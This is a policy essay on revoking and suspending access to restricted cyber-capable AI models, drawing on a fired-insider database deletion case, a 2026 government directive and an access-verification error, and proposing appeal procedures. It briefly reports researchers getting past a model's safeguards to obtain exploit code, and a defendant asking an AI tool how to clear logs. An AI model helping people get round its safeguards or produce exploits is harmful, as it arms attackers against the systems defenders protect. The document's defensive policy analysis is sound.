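Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Court papers call it Company-1, and Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies it as Opexus. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiracies involving fraud and unauthorised computer access, and had gone to prison. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company fired them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after discovering Sohaib's conviction.

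The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what prosecutors say happened next, almost minute by minute.

| Time | Event alleged in the indictment |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company fires the brothers; Sohaib's Windows account stops working |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells his brother he is still connected |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database, then orders its deletion |
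| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| By 5:52 p.m. | He has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to a federal agency from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that the deletions began during the dismissal call, while the Justice Department said when it announced the verdict that they took several hours.

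Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. The court had planned to sentence him on 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December but does not name the brother concerned.

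Opexus was evidently able to close accounts, because it closed Sohaib's on time, but it left his twin brother's open. According to CyberScoop, the company has acknowledged errors in cutting off the twins' access and says it has since improved its vetting and safeguards.

Based on the times in the indictment, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. A token that expired after an hour would have done little to stop him. If he had received one at 4:50, just as he lost his job, it would have worked until 5:50, two minutes before the end of the period in which prosecutors say he deleted the databases. A delay of minutes mattered in this case, although it was negligible in the earlier calculation.

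An employer that dismisses a holder of upper-tier access should therefore remove the access before the meeting and check that the removal has worked. With OpenAI's programme, it should make the change at least 10 to 15 minutes beforehand. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) says American employers often disable people's logins before telling them they have lost their jobs, and calls the practice neither generous nor humane. The employer could make this less harsh by withdrawing only the dangerous access early and leaving e-mail on until the conversation is over. It should also consider who else could lend the person access, since Sohaib's brother still had a working account after Sohaib's was disabled.

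### What the termination control asks for

The US catalogue of security controls that covers transfers also covers departures, in control PS-4. When someone's employment ends, the organisation must disable their access within a period it sets, cancel their credentials, hold an exit interview and collect security-related property such as keys and badges. It must also keep its own access to information and systems that the person controlled. In its guidance, NIST suggests that organisations consider disabling accounts before telling the person, particularly when dismissing them for cause.

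The Akhter case shows why the control covers more than logins. The brothers kept their company laptops after the meeting. Prosecutors say that an accomplice wiped both machines three days later and that Muneeb drove to Texas on 24 February with an identity card issued by a government agency. An AI programme would need to collect property such as laptops holding exploits and any hardware keys the employer owns. The sponsor also needs to keep the leaver's project records, because a colleague may have to find out which systems the model was testing.

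There is little good evidence on how often employers miss these steps. In a 2014 survey that Osterman Research carried out for Intermedia, a cloud software company, 89% of respondents still had a working login to at least one application from a former employer. But Intermedia sold products for managing such logins, the survey is 12 years old, and many of the applications were probably mundane. A provider cannot infer from it what share of security testers keep special access after they leave.

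In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described an intruder who had entered a state government's network through a former administrator's account. The intruder had obtained the former employee's login details, and the account still worked. Even a sponsor who reasonably trusts everyone who left on good terms has a strong reason to close their accounts, because nobody is likely to notice strange activity in an account its owner has stopped using.

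### The June 2026 directive

The Akhters' employer cut off too few people. In June 2026 Anthropic had the opposite problem.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered its foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

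A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. The most likely basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, is a 2018 export-control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular buyers in China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was new.

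The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards rather than any particular user's conduct. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. American citizens also lost access, although the order did not cover them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the wider shutdown to the order taking effect immediately when the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A sign-in identifies the account, and perhaps the country the request comes from, but not the user's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach models indirectly, through internal tools and autonomous agents. When a company's coding software sends a request, the provider may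 not know which employee is behind it.

Even this blunt withdrawal took hours. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The last successful reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and a request failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). Other customers may have lost access sooner or later. Removing a model from service probably takes much less time, so some of the delay was presumably spent reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the change.

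On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, almost 19 days after Willison's script failed. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted it was still unclear what had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's announcement describes no new nationality check, so a similar order might well have the same effect.

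A provider can cut off a single person, sponsor, tier or project only if its records show which requests belong to it. If a team of 20 shares one API key, for example, the provider has to cut off all 20 to stop one member. Giving each person separate credentials would solve this with little effort.

Recording everyone's nationality would be much harder to justify. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and collecting all their passports for an order that might never come would create a large privacy risk. Upper-tier grants cover far fewer users, and many of their sponsors already have to know which employees may see export-controlled information. When an order arrived, a provider could suspend the whole team, ask the sponsor which users the order covered, and restore the others after checking the answer. If the government accepted the sponsor's word, this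 might shorten an unnecessary suspension from weeks to a day or two.

### What revocation cannot reach

Revocation stops a holder from making new requests, but they keep the exploits on their laptop, their notes about unpatched flaws, and what they learned about getting good results from the model.

Copies can remain useful for a long time. According to the indictment, Muneeb Akhter moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords from his employer's network to computers he controlled. Prosecutors say he used them to get into other people's e-mail accounts hundreds of times, and that he booked an airline ticket with a victim's miles on 1 December 2025. The booking came more than nine months after he lost his job, and no change to his work account could have prevented it.

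A former holder can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files that make it work, and nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. Open models trail the best restricted ones by some months. Critics could therefore argue that revocation merely inconveniences people, since a determined holder will save what they need before leaving and use an open model for the rest.

The June episode gives this objection some support. Anthropic tested other models on the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report, and all of them could produce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with published weights, and Anthropic's own smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Switching off Fable 5 therefore took almost nothing away from an attacker for that task.

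But the objection overlooks that a stock of old outputs is less useful than continued access. Suppose a dishonest holder uses a model to produce two working exploits a week, and each stays useful for 60 days before the software's maker patches the flaw. While the access lasts, the holder has about 17 working exploits at any time. Within 60 days of revocation, all of them are useless. Cutting the exposure time from ten days to three also means the holder leaves with two fewer exploits. These numbers are invented, and a flaw that nobody else finds could last for years, but many saved exploits lose their value as people update their software.

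An open model is also a poor substitute for the restricted one on the hardest work, as the gap between successive releases on Zero Energy suggests. The former holder will eventually get a comparable open model, but by then approved defenders may have had months to find and patch the flaws that the restricted model could exploit, and may be using an even better model.

So revocation is worth much more at the top tiers than at the bottom. If a current open model can do everything a grant unlocks, withdrawing the grant protects almost nobody, and a provider should not spend much to revoke it within the hour. If the grant opens a model with no open equivalent, revoking it takes away the holder's strongest tool, though they keep their skills and files.

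Providers and sponsors can also limit the harm a hostile leaver can do with saved work. A sponsor can keep exploits on machines it controls, so that the person leaves with fewer copies. The provider can search its records for flaws that the model helped the person find, and warn the software's makers to patch them before the person can exploit them. It would have to search before the records are deleted, normally within 30 days for Mythos models.

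## Fair treatment when access is questioned

Revocation cuts off an honest holder as effectively as a hostile one. Someone removed by mistake loses their strongest tool within minutes and may have to explain the loss to an employer who wonders what they did. A freelance researcher can lose income, and a security team responding to an incident can lose help it was counting on.

Mistakenly suspending defenders' access does more damage as they hand over more of their work to the model. If a model does a tenth of a tester's work, the tester loses about half a day of output over five working days without it. If it does four-fifths, the tester loses about four days, so each mistake does eight times as much harm even if the provider's error rate stays the same.

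The total loss from wrongful suspensions depends as much on how long they last as on how many there are. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends 300 harmless holders a year, as in the base-rate example, and each loses $1,000 of work per working day. Together they lose $600,000 if the provider clears them in two working days, and $6 million if it takes four weeks. Reducing the number of wrongful suspensions to 30, while still taking four weeks to clear each one, would also bring the loss down to $600,000.

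### OpenAI's mistake in August

On 19 August 2026, several people wrote on OpenAI's community forum that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they had passed verification on 11 August, and another said they had kept their access for only one day. Apparent OpenAI staff posted a notice in the thread attributing the problem to a technical issue and telling a "limited set" of users to verify again. OpenAI has since accepted that the error was its own but still does not promise to approve the people it asked to reapply.

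Some users said the second check failed too. One reported three rejections, after which they could not start again on the site. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month says support staff confirmed the error and told them to reapply. The new check found them ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier result. These individual reports do not give a failure rate, because people whose second check worked had little reason to post.

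They do fit OpenAI's published rule that support staff cannot override a verification decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind a result. The rule makes sense because an impostor who fails an identity check will try to talk a support agent into ignoring it. But OpenAI could keep the rule for its support desk and still give a small, separate team the power to correct mistakes. Its troubleshooting guide mentions no such team.

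It is also unclear whether the fault removed people who qualified or approved people without checking them properly. If it did the latter, some of the later rejections were correct. A rejected user cannot tell which happened.

OpenAI could probably have left access on for two weeks while it rechecked people. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test, so leaving it on that long would have added little danger. I would not allow the same two weeks for an upper tier.

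Anthropic's programme rules describe no appeal, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to include a certificate much more than a holder whom Anthropic suspects of misuse, who may not know what to disprove.

### Reasons, a reply, a hearing and an appeal

In the US clearance system, anyone whom an agency finds unfit for access to classified information can challenge the decision. *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) requires the agency to explain its reasons in as much detail as national security permits and, on request, to provide the documents it relied on, within the limits of disclosure law. The person can hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security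 field.

Employees of defence contractors have a more formal procedure, which the eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992) sets out.

1. The government sends a *statement of reasons*, a list of specific allegations.
2. The person has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each one, and must ask for a hearing in that answer if they want one.
3. An administrative judge hears both sides, and the person can cross-examine witnesses.
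4. The judge gives a written decision, which either side can appeal.

The process can be slow. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* describes a software engineer who waited 266 days between her statement of reasons and the judge's refusal, including 43 days when a government shutdown had sent the judges home. This is only one case, and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which runs the hearings, publishes no average. Someone who loses must normally wait a year before reapplying. Even after a win, recovering lost earnings requires proof of gross negligence.

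Few cases end in denial or revocation. Jones found in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021, with 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22%. The total includes other kinds of vetting, so this rate is only a rough guide to how often people lose clearances. Hakamaa counted 627 published appeal cases, apparently for 2025, and found that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals upheld most of the original refusals. This is weak evidence that the refusals were right, because the rules resolve any doubt against the applicant.

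Under the order, however, an agency's decision that someone no longer *needs* access is final, with no hearing. An AI provider could make the same distinction. When Joanne Pike moved to sales, she needed only a quick way to correct the record if the sponsor had got the transfer wrong. If the provider had suspected her of selling exploits, it would have owed her a proper chance to answer.

A recent dispute was about who should hear that answer. The order requires the personal appearance to be before someone other than "the investigating entity". In May 2026, a Justice Department opinion concluded that DCSA, as the main investigating agency, could not hold these hearings. According to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026), the Pentagon then stopped DCSA's hearings, voided the decisions based on them, and sent the cases to DOHA.

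The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) has to review the cases that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had already decided. It checks whether the people who lost were treated unfairly and whether any decision in a person's favor harmed national security. I think this is a better model for dealing with a faulty check than asking each affected person to start again, because the provider knows which accounts the fault affected and can review them as a group.

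### Why suspension can come first

Because a hearing takes months and a dangerous holder may need only an hour to do harm, the contractor rules let officials suspend a clearance when they have a reasonable basis for seeing an imminent threat. The rules then require faster proceedings. *Clearance Suspended Under Continuous Vetting* notes that the order's review rights apply only once an agency moves to deny or revoke a clearance. Until then, a suspended person may have nothing to appeal.

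AI providers have the same reason to suspend access before explaining why. A warning gives an offender time to save exploits, delete evidence or use the remaining access. Muneeb Akhter did most of his alleged damage within about an hour of losing his job. Sometimes investigators will want the suspension delayed too. FBI agents discussed the Trenchant thefts with Williams five weeks before they confronted him with the payment records, and cutting off his access in July might have alerted him.

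A temporary suspension can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Horowitz (2024), in *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections*, examined suspensions at the FBI, where staff whose clearance is suspended are also suspended without pay. Over five years, 106 employees had their clearances suspended for at least six months. They waited an average of 527 days before they received a decision or left. This figure excludes shorter suspensions, so the average across all suspensions would be lower.

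One employee waited about 15 months for a decision to revoke, and then four more months for the information behind it. The Justice Department's rules required monthly reports on any suspension longer than 90 days, but the FBI had stopped sending them. Horowitz, then the department's inspector general, also warned that managers could use a long unpaid suspension to push somebody into resigning. A sponsor could put similar pressure on a tester who had complained about the company, by reporting a vague concern about the tester to the provider and leaving it unresolved.

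Setting an end date for a suspension guards against delay better than promising to act quickly. When the board that hears federal employment disputes reviews an indefinite suspension, it looks for "an ascertainable end", meaning an event that will end the suspension, according to FELTG's *Indefinite Suspensions*. Energy Department rules in the eCFR give a manager ten days to decide what to do with a clearance case, and a director another 30 to choose the next step unless a senior official grants more time. A provider could let each suspension expire after two weeks unless a named person renewed it and wrote down why.

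### What a provider can keep secret

Telling a holder exactly why their access is in question can help someone who is misusing it avoid detection. If a provider says that it flagged 12 requests in an hour, the holder learns to send 11. A detailed explanation might also identify the colleague who reported the concern.

The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10865* (1960), an older order for contractors, lets the government use a statement from a secret informant whom the person cannot question, but the government must give the person a summary and take into account that they could not challenge the source. Only the head of the department can then decide against them, after reviewing the case personally. Requiring this personal review makes secrecy more work for the people who want it, which discourages them from using it routinely.

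An AI provider can test a notice by asking whether an innocent holder could use it to clear their name. "We detected a violation of our policies" fails this test. A better notice would be, "Between 3 and 5 November your account wrote exploits for hospital infusion pumps, which your approved project does not cover." The holder could then send the hospital's written permission, or explain that they were on holiday and had lost an access key. This notice does not reveal the provider's detection rules or name any informant.

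Whoever decides the appeal has to see all the evidence, including what is withheld from the access holder. A reviewer who sees only the summary given to the holder cannot tell whether it is accurate.

### Do rechecks stop people from seeking help?

A holder who is in debt or depressed has more reason to hide the problem if asking for help creates a record that might lead to losing access. Untreated problems tend to get worse, and a secret debt makes the holder easier to blackmail or bribe. An intrusive recheck could therefore increase the risk it is meant to find.

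Suppose 100 holders have serious money trouble. Perhaps 40 would tell a sponsor that offers advice and lighter duties, but perhaps only ten would tell one that removes everyone who comes forward. The stricter sponsor would not know about 30 people whom the other could have helped.

The 1995 order tries to prevent this. Agencies must tell cleared staff where to get help with money, mental health and addiction. They may not judge people unfavourably solely because they had mental health counselling. They can count the counselling in a person's favour, although it may lead to further questions.

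Official figures suggest that the fear of losing a clearance over mental health is mostly mistaken. According to DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025), adjudicators took 7.7 million actions between 2012 and 2023, and about 142,000 involved psychological concerns. They denied or revoked eligibility for 1,165 people who had both a psychological concern and another kind of concern. A further 178 people received a statement of reasons or a decision letter on psychological grounds alone, and none of them lost eligibility solely for seeking care. Even if all 178 lost their eligibility, the two groups together would account for fewer than 1 in 100 cases with a psychological concern.

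The later count calls for caution because an earlier DCSA fact sheet, which Jones cites, gave only 12 denials or revocations on psychological grounds alone for 2012 to 2018. Either such cases became much more common or the two counts measure different things. The later count may include people who received a statement of reasons and then kept their clearance.

The figures also leave out suspensions. Jones reports that in 2017 only 2 of 486 contractor denials cited psychological conditions, compared with 11 of the 114 reasons listed for suspensions. The lists cover different periods and the numbers are small. Still, someone suspended for a year and then reinstated would not appear among the denials, and might reasonably warn colleagues to keep quiet about such conditions.

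Of those 486 denials, 378 cited finances, so a cleared worker has more reason to fear losing a clearance over debt than over therapy. The figures do not show how many of the people denied on financial grounds had asked for help, or whether asking would have counted in their favour.

None of this shows how many people avoid care. DCSA (2024) cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that many service members do not regularly seek help for mental health symptoms. Their reasons included a belief in self-reliance, worry about how supervisors and colleagues would react, and a shortage of care. DCSA adds that people with clearances fear losing them. This suggests that fear plays a part, but it does not separate the effect of vetting from the other reasons. I find it plausible that vetting deters people from seeking care, though the effect is unmeasured. That is enough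 to rule out collecting medical records, but not enough to rule out rechecks.

DCSA says that when people with psychological conditions lost eligibility, it was usually because they had ignored medical advice or had not sought care they clearly needed. A provider or sponsor could similarly ask whether a holder's trouble affects their work with the model and what the holder is doing about it.

### Who carries the burden

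An employee at a large sponsor can usually ask an administrator or account manager to follow up on a mistake, while an independent researcher has only a support form. Some individuals cannot meet OpenAI's security conditions because Advanced Account Security is unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts. Belonging to a small business workspace does not exempt a person from those conditions.

OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region. An appeal can't help someone excluded because of where they live, since there is no mistake about them to correct. A provider can treat these applicants most fairly by publishing the rule and applying it before asking them for a passport.

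Nationality raises a similar problem. Under the 1995 order, a foreign national can get only limited access to classified information, for a specific project, and normally only if investigators can cover the last ten years of their life. Someone who has done nothing wrong may fail that test because their country keeps poor records. A private provider does not have to use the same test, although a government can impose a harsher rule, as the June 2026 directive did. When the provider has a choice, it should ask what a missing record would have shown and accept other evidence of it, such as a reference from a known security team.

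Repeated identity checks are a further burden. Techzine reports that under a privacy policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic may ask users of its consumer plans for identity documents. Depending on the method, the company can store a scan of the document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's facial geometry. If the facial data leaks, the user cannot change it as they would a password. The policy does not cover business subscriptions, so it is more likely to affect independent researchers than a sponsor's employees.

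Each additional check gives honest holders another chance to be wrongly rejected. If software wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users each time, and the errors are random, monthly checks would reject about 21% of honest holders at least once in two years. In practice, errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those whose documents the software reads badly. Three rejections in a row would happen to one person in a million if errors were random, but to one in eight people whom the software rejects half the time. Among honest holders, a lockout after three failed attempts would therefore mostly affect those the software often rejects.

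A provider can avoid most of this by checking a user's face and identity document once, linking the result to a hardware key, and repeating the check only after a lost key, a suspicious sign-in or a change of account. It can then delete the images, if the law allows. The 1995 order limits financial checks in a similar way. Cleared employees consent in advance to the release of bank, credit and travel records, but agencies can use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as when there are credible signs of excessive debt or unexplained wealth.

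### A company that owes nobody access

A provider might reply that it owes nobody a hearing. A private company can generally choose its customers, within the limits of its contracts and discrimination law. Even the clearance system offers less protection than its procedures suggest. The 1995 order states that its review section creates no rights, and an agency head can bypass the procedures on security grounds. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told a court in May that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason.

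Nobody has a general right to a model that writes exploits, but a provider that has let a hospital's security team build its work around one has a responsibility not to withdraw access carelessly. Fairness also benefits the provider, because it cannot learn which of its checks are faulty if it never hears from people whose access was wrongly removed.

### A procedure both sides could accept

The procedure should depend on why access is in doubt. The deadlines below are my suggestions, and a provider could shorten them for teams handling a live attack.

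| Reason for the doubt | What the provider does first | How the holder can respond | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job or project has ended | Removes access and says so | Ask the sponsor to correct the record | One working day |
| The account may not be secure | Suspends access at once | Secure the account and pass one identity check | One working day after the fix |
| Suspected misuse | Suspends upper-tier access at once; may ask questions first at the lowest tier | Reply with evidence and request a separate review | Ten working days |
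| Debt, illness or other personal trouble | Talks to the holder or sponsor, and leaves access on unless there is a sign of immediate danger | Propose safeguards, such as a lower tier for a time | 30 days |
| The provider's own error | Restores qualified holders and rechecks the rest as a group | Nothing, unless the recheck fails | One working day to restore |

When a provider stops access over suspected misuse, it should tell the holder within a day and, within three working days, give reasons specific enough for the holder to answer. A senior manager could delay either message for up to two weeks if sending it would endanger an investigation, and would have to renew the delay in writing. Somebody who took no part in the original decision would then review the case, with access to all the evidence and the power to restore the grant. If the holder wins, the provider should tell the sponsor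 that the concern was unfounded and make sure it does not count against the holder later.

This leaves the provider free to act within minutes, protect its detection methods and refuse people it has good reason to distrust. It would also take fairly little staff time. If a programme of 10,000 holders produced 300 contested cases a year and each took three hours to review, one person could do the work in about half a year.
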